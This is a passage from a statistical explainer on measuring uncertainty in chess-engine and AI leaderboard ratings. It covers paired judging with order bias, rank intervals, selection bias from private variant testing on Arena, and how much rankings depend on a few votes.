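The average score per pair is 1 point. Adding up each result's squared distance from 1, weighted by its frequency, gives a variance of 0.142 per pair. The three-outcome analysis gives each game a variance of 0.62/4 = 0.155, or 0.310 for two independent games. After 20,000 games, the standard error is therefore 1.3 Elo points when calculated from pairs and 1.9 when calculated from single games. The single-game analysis would need 2.2 times as many games for the same precision.

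Each cluster has two games with a correlation of −0.54, so the design effect is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. Because the correlation is negative, these games give more information than the same number of independent games. Over half of the pairs in the table are even, and in most of those White won both games, which reflects a lopsided opening rather than any difference between the engines. The five-outcome analysis treats these pairs as even, while the three-outcome analysis counts their games as evidence of high variability.

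Measured gains agree with the formula. Laskos found in *Error margins via resampling (jackknifing)* that the five-outcome variance was 10–15% smaller than the three-outcome variance for balanced openings and 2 to 2.5 times smaller for unbalanced ones. For balanced openings, two rough estimates in the forum thread *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* put the typical bias at about 70 Elo points, which makes b about 0.1. If 65% of games are draws, the formula predicts a saving of 11%. Fishtest uses the difference between the two variances to estimate how biased its opening book is.

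The extreme case is a version that plays itself with the same fixed amount of search for every move. The second game of each pair repeats the first exactly, so every pair scores 1 point and the variance is zero. In the same thread, Michel suggested exploiting this for closely related versions. Their paired games would be so alike that scores would move towards 50%, but the variance might shrink even faster, which would raise normalized Elo.

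### Swapping the answers before an AI judge

AI judges often favour whichever answer they read first, much as White has an advantage in chess. If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good, and a team always puts model A's answer first, A gains about 70 Elo points from the bias alone. Putting the answers in random order removes this bias on average. Judging each pair of answers twice, once in each order, cancels it for every prompt.

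The second verdict is worth less than a second chess game, though. Two engines play a new game from the same opening, while the judge reads the same two answers again. If A's answer was clearly better in one order, it probably will be in the other, which makes the two verdicts positively correlated. Let q be the judge's lean towards A on a given prompt, beyond the effect of order. Between AI models that are level overall, the variance per verdict becomes

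(1 − t)/4 + variance of q − average of b²

Suppose there are no ties, q has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, and the first position adds 10 points. The variance is 0.25 + 0.1225 − 0.01 = 0.3625, so the design effect is 1.45 and two verdicts give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Treating them as two independent games would make the interval 17% too narrow.

When a judge compares the same two answers in both orders, the safe approach is to treat the two verdicts as one observation with five possible outcomes (0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points), as Fishtest does with pairs of chess games. If the judge always picks the answer in the same position, each model then gets 1 point, which correctly counts as a tie. Judging both orders makes sense when prompts are scarce. When they are plentiful, using the second judge call on a new prompt, with the answers in random order, gives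 more information.

Comparing two AI models on the same prompts helps for a similar reason. When both face the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, and the difference between them is steadier than either score alone. Miller gives the variance of the difference as

(variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × their covariance) / number of questions

When two AI models answer the same questions, and their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what two separate sets of questions would give. Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, apparently through an arithmetic slip, and gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference. The formula gives 727. The same gain is available on any test that puts the same prompts to every model, such as Arena-Hard-Auto, but not across Arena battles,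 because users write a new prompt each time.

### AI models that perform alike

Two AI models' performances can also be correlated within a single game. Versions from the same company often share training data and habits, so they tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the noise in a comparison is equally large for every pair.

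Stoica and colleagues, whose tie thresholds came up earlier, drop this assumption. Their rating model divides each rating gap by a number s for that pair:

s² = variance of A's performance + variance of B's performance − 2 × their covariance

If A and B are alike, their covariance is large and s is small, so a modest rating gap produces a lopsided result. To limit the number of extra parameters, the covariances are built from a few underlying factors that all the AI models share.

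This fits the finding by Bakshi and colleagues that votes between versions of the same AI model are more lopsided than the ratings predict. With ties dropped, their stretch factor is 1.37, which would result if the performances of two versions had a correlation of about 0.47 and those of unrelated AI models had none. Under the half-point rule, the factor is 1.19, which implies a correlation of about 0.3.

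Stoica and colleagues found that adding covariance changed the ranking more than changing the tie formula did. One reason is that covariance changes how much a win over each opponent counts. Under the standard formula, beating a closely related model narrowly but consistently counts the same as beating an unrelated one by the same margin. With covariance, the win over the related model implies a smaller difference in strength.

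A larger change in the ranking isn't evidence of a better ranking. The version of Rao and Kupper's formula with covariance terms and extra tie parameters did worse on held-out votes than the simple version.

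## How should uncertainty about a rank be reported?

In the July 2025 votes that LMArena used to demonstrate Arena-Rank, the ratings of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were each uncertain by about ±6.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro led its nearest rival by 26 points, so it could only be first. But o3 had eight rivals within 20 points, so it could be anywhere from second to ninth.

A score interval describes the uncertainty in one model's rating, but the model's rank also depends on the ratings of all the others, which are estimates too. A model can also drop a place without any change in its own rating if a stronger model is added.

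### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena derives ranks from the score intervals. For an AI model M, the two ends of the range are

best rank = 1 + number of AI models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other AI models whose upper end is above M's lower end

M's best rank is the rank it would have if its true rating were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the rank it would have in the opposite case.

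Arena used to publish only each AI model's best rank. LMArena acknowledged that this gave high ranks to AI models with wide intervals, such as new ones. It announced the present rule on 14 November 2025, according to its blog index (LMArena, 2026). The leaderboard now gives each AI model a raw rank (its place in the order of scores, with no ties) and a rank spread from best to worst.

The ten ratings published with Arena-Rank illustrate the rule. The spreads are based on only these ten AI models, so some would extend beyond tenth place on the full list.

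| Raw rank | AI model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124.1 | 1,117.6 to 1,130.5 | 1–1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,097.9 | 1,082.0 to 1,113.8 | 2–6 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1,093.3 | 1,078.4 to 1,108.3 | 2–8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1,079.4 | 1,072.9 to 1,085.9 | 2–9 |
| 5 | ChatGPT-4o | 1,078.1 | 1,071.3 to 1,084.9 | 2–9 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1,074.8 | 1,064.6 to 1,085.1 | 2–10 |
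| 7 | DeepSeek R1 | 1,074.5 | 1,067.2 to 1,081.8 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Grok 3 Preview | 1,071.3 | 1,063.7 to 1,078.9 | 3–10 |
| 9 | Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1,067.2 | 1,059.4 to 1,075.0 | 4–10 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061.3 | 1,055.3 to 1,067.2 | 6–10 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies wholly above o3's, so o3's best rank is 2. Eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have upper ends above 1,072.9, the lower end of o3's interval, so o3's worst rank is 9.

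Under the old rule, five AI models would have shared second place, including the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek R1 would have been third. The preview's rating and R1's were 0.3 points apart, and the preview would have ranked higher only because its interval was wider.

The bias would be larger on today's longer list. In the tie-free version of the table that Arena published in mid-November 2026, the AI model in 24th place had a rating of 1,499 ±13 from 2,974 votes and a rank spread of 9–48. The old rule would have put it ninth, one place above a model rated 1,504 ±5 from 55,783 votes.

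Spreads are wide wherever ratings are close together, even when there are many votes. The AI model in 50th place had 53,624 votes and an interval of only ±4, but its spread was 32–60. On boards with few votes, the spread can be wide enough to make the raw rank nearly meaningless. On Arena's French-language board in December 2025, a model from the Chinese company Baidu was first with 179 votes and a spread of 1–38. Every top-ten model's spread included first place.

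### Two ways to misread the ranges

The votes can separate two competitors whose intervals overlap, though many people assume otherwise. Grok 4's interval starts at 1,078.4 and Grok 3 Preview's ends at 1,078.9, so they overlap slightly, but Grok 4 leads by 22.1 points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the standard error of that gap is √(57.8 + 14.9) = 8.5 points, so the lead is 2.6 standard errors.

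The overlap test is too strict for a single pair because it requires a gap large enough to cover both ratings being wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. When two ratings are equally precise, their 95% intervals separate only once the gap between the ratings reaches 2.77 times its standard error. Two equally strong models would show a gap that large about 0.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

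Rank spreads cause the opposite mistake, making models look tied when their scores clearly differ. According to LMArena's announcement, "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". The March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a spread of 2–6 and Llama 4 Maverick 4–10, so they would count as tied. But the preview's whole score interval lies above Llama's, and its lead of 31 points is 3.4 standard errors. Either model could be fifth, but the preview would be fifth only if several models other than Llama overtook it, and Llama would still be behind it.

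Taken literally, LMArena's statement means that all 36 pairs among the nine AI models below first place are tied. The score intervals separate 8 of those pairs. Testing each gap directly, with the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, separates 19. That number may be too high, because 36 tests at the 5% level would produce nearly two false positives on average even if all nine models were equally good.

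### From gaps to ranks

A rank confidence interval should therefore start from the gaps between models' scores and correct for the number of comparisons. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) explain that reading ranks off separate score intervals is generally invalid. Tiny errors in two ratings can swap their order, and the resulting ranges may contain the true rank too often or not often enough, depending on the models' true strengths. They take their approach from Mogstad and colleagues (2024), who built rank intervals from pairwise differences to compare neighbourhoods by social mobility and countries by school results.

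Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, give a simple procedure of this kind, based on earlier work by the statistician Sture Holm. For one AI model A on a list of M:

1. Measure A's gap to every rival in standard errors, allowing for the covariance of the two ratings.
2. Count the rivals that are significantly better than A. The best rank is 1 plus that count.
3. Count the rivals that are significantly worse than A. The worst rank is M minus that count.

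When a model is compared with several rivals, the threshold for a significant difference has to account for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each one. Holm's correction is less strict. It sorts the tests from smallest p-value to largest, then divides the error rate by the full number of tests for the first, by one fewer for the second, and so on, stopping at the first test that misses its threshold.

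The March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has nine rivals, and the procedure allows a 2.5% error rate for its best rank and another 2.5% for its worst. To count as significant, its largest lead in standard errors must therefore be at least 2.77, the next 2.73, then 2.69 and 2.64. The preview leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.23 standard errors, Llama 4 Maverick by 3.39 and Grok 3 Preview by 2.96, all of which are significant. Its lead over DeepSeek R1 is 2.62, just under 2.64, so the procedure stops. Three rivals are significantly worse, so the preview's worst rank is 10 − 3 = 7.

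### One rank at a time, or all of them at once

This procedure gives marginal coverage, which means that for any AI model chosen in advance, the interval contains the true rank at least 95% of the time. With 45 models, about two intervals could be wrong.

However, people usually look at whichever AI model came first, not one they chose in advance, and that model may have come first by luck. Suppose 20 AI models are equally strong and their ratings have independent errors. Each model's 95% score interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value. For whichever model comes first, the chance is about 40%, because 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40.

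Simultaneous coverage solves this by requiring all the intervals to be correct at once 95% of the time, so the guarantee still holds for any interval a reader picks out afterwards. The procedure treats all the comparisons on the list as a single family. The ten AI models above have 90 ordered pairs, so the clearest gap must reach 3.26 standard errors, instead of 2.77, to count as a difference.

| AI model | Arena's rank spread | Marginal 95% rank interval | Simultaneous 95% rank interval |
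|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1–1 | 1–1 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 2–6 | 2–7 | 1–8 |
| Grok 4 | 2–8 | 2–8 | 2–9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3–10 | 2–10 | 2–10 |
| Grok 3 Preview | 3–10 | 3–10 | 2–10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 4–10 | 4–10 | 3–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6–10 | 7–10 | 6–10 |

The other three AI models have the same range under every method. These figures ignore the covariances, because LMArena's table gives only each rating's own variance.

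Arena's spreads are close to the marginal intervals here partly by coincidence. When two ratings are equally precise, their score intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Holm's method requires the same gap at its first step when there are nine rivals. That requirement rises to 3.25 on a list of 45 models and 3.85 on a list of 427, while the overlap rule stays at 2.77.

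Simultaneous coverage makes even first place uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads its own March preview by 26 points, or 3.0 standard errors, which is convincing if that is the only pair being compared but not if it is the clearest of 90 pairs. Marginal coverage is enough for a company asking where its own AI model stands, but a journalist writing about whichever model is on top this week needs simultaneous coverage.

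Neither kind of interval fixes faulty inputs, such as standard errors that treat one person's votes as independent.

### Do the ranges contain the true rank?

Neuhof and Benjamini tested their procedure on simulated benchmarks with 10 or 30 competitors, whose true order they knew. They compared it with a bootstrap that ranks the competitors in each redraw and discards the most extreme ranks at either end.

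When some competitors had the same true strength, the bootstrap's ranges contained the true rank only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the new procedure. When all strengths differed, the figures were 98% for the bootstrap and 99.9% for the new procedure.

The bootstrap gives rank intervals that are too narrow when models are equal. If ten models are exactly equal, none has a single true rank, and Neuhof and Benjamini require each model's interval to include all ten places. But one of the ten will have scored highest by luck. When the data are resampled, that model will still usually rank near the top and hardly ever last, so its bootstrap interval will leave out the lowest places.

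Two AI models are unlikely to be exactly equal in strength, so the 66% figure overstates the risk for a real leaderboard. The simulation also used numerical scores from competitors who all faced the same test items, rather than votes between pairs. Still, several AI models at the top of Arena's list are within a few points of one another, and the bootstrap is least reliable when scores are that close. The new procedure's intervals, by contrast, are wider than they need to be, since they contain the truth 99.9% of the time. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest narrowing them with methods that account for correlations between competitors, though these need more computing.

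They also applied the procedure to the 140,000 Arena votes, counting "both are bad" as a tie and using the full covariances from a version of LMArena's code. They kept the 45 AI models with more than 2,000 games. The marginal rank interval was identical to Arena's spread for 23 of these models, wider for 21 and narrower for one.

Of the 21 intervals that widened, 16 grew by only one or two places. Claude Sonnet 4's interval changed the most, from 27–32 to 25–35. The intervals of the top ten models did not change, so the correction would not have altered any claim about the top of that leaderboard.

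Holm's procedure explains why the changes were mostly in the middle of the list. To find the best rank of the AI model in 20th place, it tests whether each of the other 44 is better. The tests for the 25 models below it never pass, so they stay in the count and keep the threshold high for the close rivals above. For the model in last place, nearly all the tests pass, and the threshold for the final few falls towards 1.96. That model's range was the one that narrowed, from 43–45 to 44–45.

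A rank also depends on which models are included. In the reanalysis, o3's spread is 2–7, compared with 2–9 among the ten AI models above. The reanalysis left out Grok 4 and the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro because they had too few games, and without them o3 could fall no lower than seventh.

### Ranks on a new task

A confidence interval for a rank narrows as votes accumulate, but the rank still reflects average performance across everything in the data. An AI model that is fifth on average may be first at one task and fifteenth at another, however many votes are collected.

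Neuhof and Benjamini therefore propose a second range, called a rank prediction interval, for the rank an AI model would have on a new task. They calculate a rank confidence interval for each task, then sort the lower ends and upper ends separately and cut off the extremes. With 51 tasks and their chosen setting, the prediction interval runs from the 13th-smallest lower end to the 39th-smallest upper end.

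They tried this on TabArena, a benchmark that compares machine-learning methods on tables of data, with 44 methods and 51 datasets. One version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that predicts from the most similar past cases, had a higher Elo rating than five other methods, but the prediction intervals put every version of k-nearest neighbours at the bottom.

Two of the best methods, RealMLP and CatBoost, had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's was precise on some and very uncertain on others. Reporting a single range for each method hides this difference.

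The guarantee is also much weaker than 95%. With the setting used for TabArena, the interval is guaranteed to contain the true rank on only 45% of new tasks. In simulations without equal or correlated competitors, intervals at that setting contained the true rank 73% to 99% of the time. The method assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones and requires every competitor's results on every task. Arena's prompt categories are a poor fit because one prompt can belong to several categories.

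*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, July 2026) shows that the choice of what to treat as a repetition can matter more than the statistical method. Neuhof and Benjamini tested 15 AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt.

If each answer counts as one observation, there are 570,000 per AI model, and every AI model gets a single rank. If each subject counts as one observation, there are only 57 per AI model, and the ranks overlap, so three AI models could each be fourth. The average scores are the same in both analyses, but only the second accounts for how they might change with a different choice of subjects.

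Treating each wording as one observation gave ranks almost as definite as the first analysis, because changing the subject altered the order of these AI models more than rewording the prompt did. Having more wordings than subjects was not the reason, since a random 57 of the 100 wordings gave consistent results.

Definite ranks can also exaggerate trivial differences. With enough data, two AI models a tenth of a point apart will have different ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, under which one AI model counts as better only if its lead significantly exceeds a set amount. With a margin of 2 percentage points on MMLU, the rank intervals overlapped even when each answer counted separately.

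A margin would also suit head-to-head ratings. Suppose the smallest gap that matters is 10 points, which is a 51.4% win rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over its March preview exceeds that by 16 points, or 1.85 standard errors, which is less than the required 1.96. Its marginal rank interval therefore becomes 1–2 instead of 1–1. Analysts have to choose the margin before seeing the results, or by using a separate part of the data.

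### Comparing the formats

The three highest-rated AI models in Arena's tie-free table from mid-November 2026 illustrate what a reader can learn from each format. The probabilities assume that errors are independent and that all ratings were equally likely beforehand.

| Format | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | Meta's AI model in third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and 95% interval | 1,550 ±13 | 1,547 ±7 | 1,533 ±8 |
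| Rank spread | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–7 |
| Tier, by overlap with the leader | First | First | First |
| Probability of being the best | 65% | 35% | Under 0.1% |
| Expected share of decisive votes against Carbon | n/a | 49.6% | 47.6% |

The rank spread for Meta's AI model includes first place, but the model's chance of being the best is less than one in a thousand. It would be the best only if its rating were too low and the ratings of both Google models were too high. The spread allows for all of these errors at once but does not account for how unlikely the combination is.

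Many visitors want to know which model is best, so a ranking can report each model's probability of being the best. These probabilities add up to 100% across the list, but they reflect only a model's chance of coming first, not how close it is likely to come. If ten models at the top were practically identical, each would have about a 10% chance, which looks poor even if all ten are excellent. Like any Bayesian probability, the probability of being the best also depends on the prior.

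Tiers are easy to read but create sharp boundaries where none exist. Suppose a tier contains every AI model whose score interval overlaps that of the tier's highest-rated member. Among the ten AI models from July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro is then alone in the first tier. The second runs from its March preview to its May preview, and the third starts with DeepSeek R1, which is only 0.3 points behind the May preview. Moving the boundaries would not solve this, because two models can each be indistinguishable from a third but not from each other. Grok 4's interval overlaps o3's, and o3's overlaps Llama 4 Maverick's, but Grok 4's lies entirely above Llama 4 Maverick's.

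The pairwise win rate is the only format in the table that shows how much the choice matters. Someone who picked Meta's AI model over Carbon would have the losing model in about 52 of 100 decisive votes instead of 50. The win rate needs its own interval because the gap is uncertain, and a full list of 427 AI models has too many pairs to print. A page that let readers choose any two AI models and see the gap, its interval and the win rate would avoid both problems. It would also use the covariances, which readers cannot work out from separate intervals.

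### What leaderboards publish

Arena's detailed table gives the raw rank, the rank spread, the score with its interval, and the number of votes, which is more than most rankings give. The main table on its redesigned overview page, dated 22 November 2026, has columns for rank, score, cost per task and price. Arena describes the leader there as "7 points above rank 2", a lead of only 1.2 standard errors.

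TabArena publishes Elo ratings with 95% intervals but no range of ranks. Readers have to work out which ranks are uncertain from how the intervals overlap, with the risks described above.

Another site, LLM Stats, combines the estimate and its uncertainty into one number. *How we measure AI* (2026) describes its rating, which is based on blind preference votes, as a TrueSkill lower bound, the mean minus three standard deviations. Suppose model A has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, while model B has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A's published rating is 24 and B's is 25.6, so B ranks higher, although A has an 82% chance of being stronger.

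Ranking AI models by a lower bound is the reverse of Arena's old rule, which ranked them by the best case and so favoured those with few votes. A lower bound keeps a new model from ranking high on a few lucky wins, but the model then needs many votes before its rank reflects its strength. Both rules combine a model's estimated strength and the uncertainty about it into one number, and readers cannot separate the two without also seeing the mean and standard deviation.

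## What errors do the published intervals leave out?

A score interval, and any range of ranks built from it, describes how far a rating might have moved if other people had voted on other prompts. Even when the formula allows for dependence between votes, the interval contains the true rating at its stated rate only if nobody chooses which rating to publish by looking at the results and the rating model accurately describes how people vote. Neither condition fully holds on Arena.

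### Publishing the best of several variants

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of an AI model on Arena. Their ratings will still differ by chance, and the highest will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. If the developer releases that variant and withdraws the rest, the published 95% interval is centered on the inflated rating. With N variants, it contains the true rating with a probability of about 0.975 to the power N.

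| Equal variants tested | Average inflation in standard errors | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each | How often the 95% interval contains the true rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.1 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 21.5 | 12.4 | 28% |

The figures in points use the simple rule from earlier with 24% ties. With two variants, the interval still contains the true rating 95% of the time, but nearly all its misses are ratings that are too high. More test votes reduce the inflation in points but don't improve the last column, because the interval shrinks at the same rate.

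### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this kind of testing was common. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They combined about two million battles from several sources, including 5,800 they scraped from the site between January and March 2025 to see which companies had anonymous models there. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, and no academic lab had any private variants.

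The paper estimates the benefit of submitting several variants in two ways, with a simulation and with an experiment on the real site. The simulated gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In the experiment, Cohere submitted the same small AI model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

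Arena replied that the effect is far smaller and fades. It said that the original plot of the simulation had nothing to do with its data, because it showed the maximum of a growing number of draws from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had picked. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. (The paper's text describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so its plot may have changed after the complaint, which would explain the two figures.)

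In the table above, luck alone produces a gain of 12.4 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's figure of 11. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, about twelve times what luck produces after 3,000 votes. The simulated gain must therefore have come almost entirely from differences in quality that the simulation assumed.

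The result of the experiment with identical copies is also consistent with chance. The two scores had margins of about ±21, so the 17-point gap is 1.1 standard errors. Two identical copies with margins that wide typically score about 12 points apart, and a developer who keeps the higher-scoring one gains 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

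Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates these two sources of gain, and the separation can be put into a formula. Let s be the standard error of each variant's rating, σ the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths, and e the number from the table's second column. The published rating then exceeds the average variant's true strength by

e × √(σ² + s²)

A share σ²/(σ² + s²) of this is real improvement, and the rest is luck. Suppose σ = 15 points and each of the ten variants has 1,000 votes. The winner's rating will be about 27 points above the average variant's, of which 19 are real and 8 are luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair, but "best" means best liked by Arena's voters, and a company that can test only one variant doesn't get the 19 points.

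Arena is less convincing when it calls the remaining luck negligible. Eleven points is more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026, and 50 variants with only 1,000 votes each would produce about 21 points of inflation.

The inflation from a lucky test result shrinks as new votes come in. If a variant gets 3,000 votes in testing and 24,000 after its release, and the rating pools them all, an 11-point inflation falls to 1.2 points. It stops shrinking when Arena retires the AI model from battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public AI models had more or less stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47.

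### Was the testing secret, and was the sampling unfair?

Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy, while Arena says that it published the rules in March 2024. In a post that month, LMSYS (2024) did say that companies could test unreleased AI models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw an entry. In its reply, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that anyone may test several variants, which implies that the old one did not. Arena had therefore disclosed the practice of private testing but not its scale.

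The other main criticism in the paper is that some AI models appear in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Ten times as many votes makes an interval about a third as wide. The uneven sampling mostly affects precision, because Arena's reweighting is designed to keep the ratings unbiased.

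Developers whose models appear in more battles also get more data about what voters ask and like. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from all battles. Arena objected that open models had received 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%, as it understood the paper to claim. But the two sides nearly agree, since Singh and colleagues give 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with published weights, 38.6% in total.

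*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much such data help by training an AI model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Arena replied that ArenaHard contains no human votes. ArenaHard scores do correlate closely with Arena ratings, but that correlation was measured on AI models that mostly weren't trained to do well on ArenaHard. The experiment shows that training on Arena's prompts can help with Arena-style prompts, but the gain in human votes is unknown.

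### Arena's rules now

Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, lets every company test several variants before release, as capacity allows. Arena still shares the results privately and lists only publicly available AI models. Each battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. A company that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested, and Arena delists the model if the released version differs.

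The "preliminary" mark described earlier covers more cases than the one Arena planned in its reply. The planned mark was to apply only when a company tested more than ten variants at once, and to end after 2,000 new votes.

Arena has not adopted two of the paper's main proposals, to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. The policy also doesn't require the number of variants to appear next to a score, so a reader who sees a new AI model in first place can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

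### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

One way round this is to calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a lead unconvincing, as *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does. The simplest version of the calculation divides the permitted error rate, 5%, by the chance that a single AI model no better than its rival would show a lead that large. A lead of 2 standard errors remains convincing with up to 2 variants, a lead of 2.5 with up to 8, and a lead of 3 with up to 37.

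These counts can be too strict for fixed tests, where all the variants answer the same questions. Variants of one AI model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores share many of the same chance errors and the best score is less inflated. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants can require the same caution as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar they are. Arena's voters bring different prompts to each variant, so the variants share few chance errors and this reduction mostly doesn't apply.

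Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked AI models by their scores on six fixed tests. Even assuming no hidden variants, 391 of the 394 comparisons between neighbours on the list were not significant, so hidden testing matters only for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing. The leader was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its closest rival from another company. That lead remains significant with up to 11 hidden variants under the simple calculation, and with up to 13 to 17 if the variants are as alike as those Yang and Chen measured. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 1.2 standard errors in November 2026 is not significant even without hidden variants.

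Selection also happens when every company submits only one AI model, because sorting a list by score moves the lucky entries up. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on 14 benchmarks with fixed tasks. The method repeatedly draws a smaller random set of tasks, ranks the AI models on it, and records how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. The average excess, rescaled to the full number of tasks, estimates how much luck raised the real winner's score. The draws are smaller because a full-sized bootstrap, as noted earlier, is unreliable when scores are close.

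The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the correction. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues picked the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The correction cut the typical error from 2.4 points to 0.7.

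None of these benchmarks uses votes, so the sizes don't apply to Arena. The same calculation would work there with votes in place of tasks.

### Rankings that depend on a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader in a public set of Chatbot Arena data. Both votes recorded losses by one version of GPT-4 to AI models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place.

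Trying every possible pair of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimate each vote's influence from a formula. Removing a vote shifts an AI model's rating by roughly

173.7 × (expected score − actual score) / (sum of p(1 − p) over its games)

where p is its expected score in each game. The method calculates how each vote affects the gap between two AI models, removes the votes that support the leader most, and refits the ratings to check that the order really changes. It can miss cases, but every change it reports is real.

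An unexpected loss affects an AI model's rating the most. If a model has played 5,000 games against roughly equal opponents, removing one loss in a game it had a 95% chance of winning raises its rating by 0.13 points. Removing two such losses could therefore reverse a lead of only about a quarter of a point.

| Data | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change the group sharing first place |
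|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The last column uses Arena's old rule, under which AI models with overlapping intervals could share first place. Intervals don't remove the sensitivity, because some AI model will fall just to one side of any cut-off. Removing 17 of 109,892 results also changed the leader in a set of basketball games, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

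An interval describes how results vary when votes vary at random, while Huang and colleagues look for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When they instead removed votes at random from the human votes on Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials with 1% removed and in 97 of 100 with 0.1% removed. Removing a share f of the votes at random moves a gap by about √f standard errors, so both results imply a lead of only 0.06 or 0.07 standard errors. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, as an interval for the gap between them would also have shown.

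The small percentages seem worse than they are. In a direct match of n games without ties, removing z√n of the leader's wins erases a lead of z standard errors. In a match of a million games, a lead of 3 standard errors is very solid evidence, yet removing 0.3% of the games, all wins for the leader, would erase it. GPT-4's two losses weren't necessarily mistakes either, since a model that wins 95% of its games against weak opponents still loses one in 20.

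The method is most useful for finding the votes that a close result depends on, so that someone can read them. It doesn't require votes to be independent. Neither the method nor the intervals check for deliberate manipulation, and a few hundred coordinated votes can change the order at the top of a large leaderboard.

### One rating for every prompt

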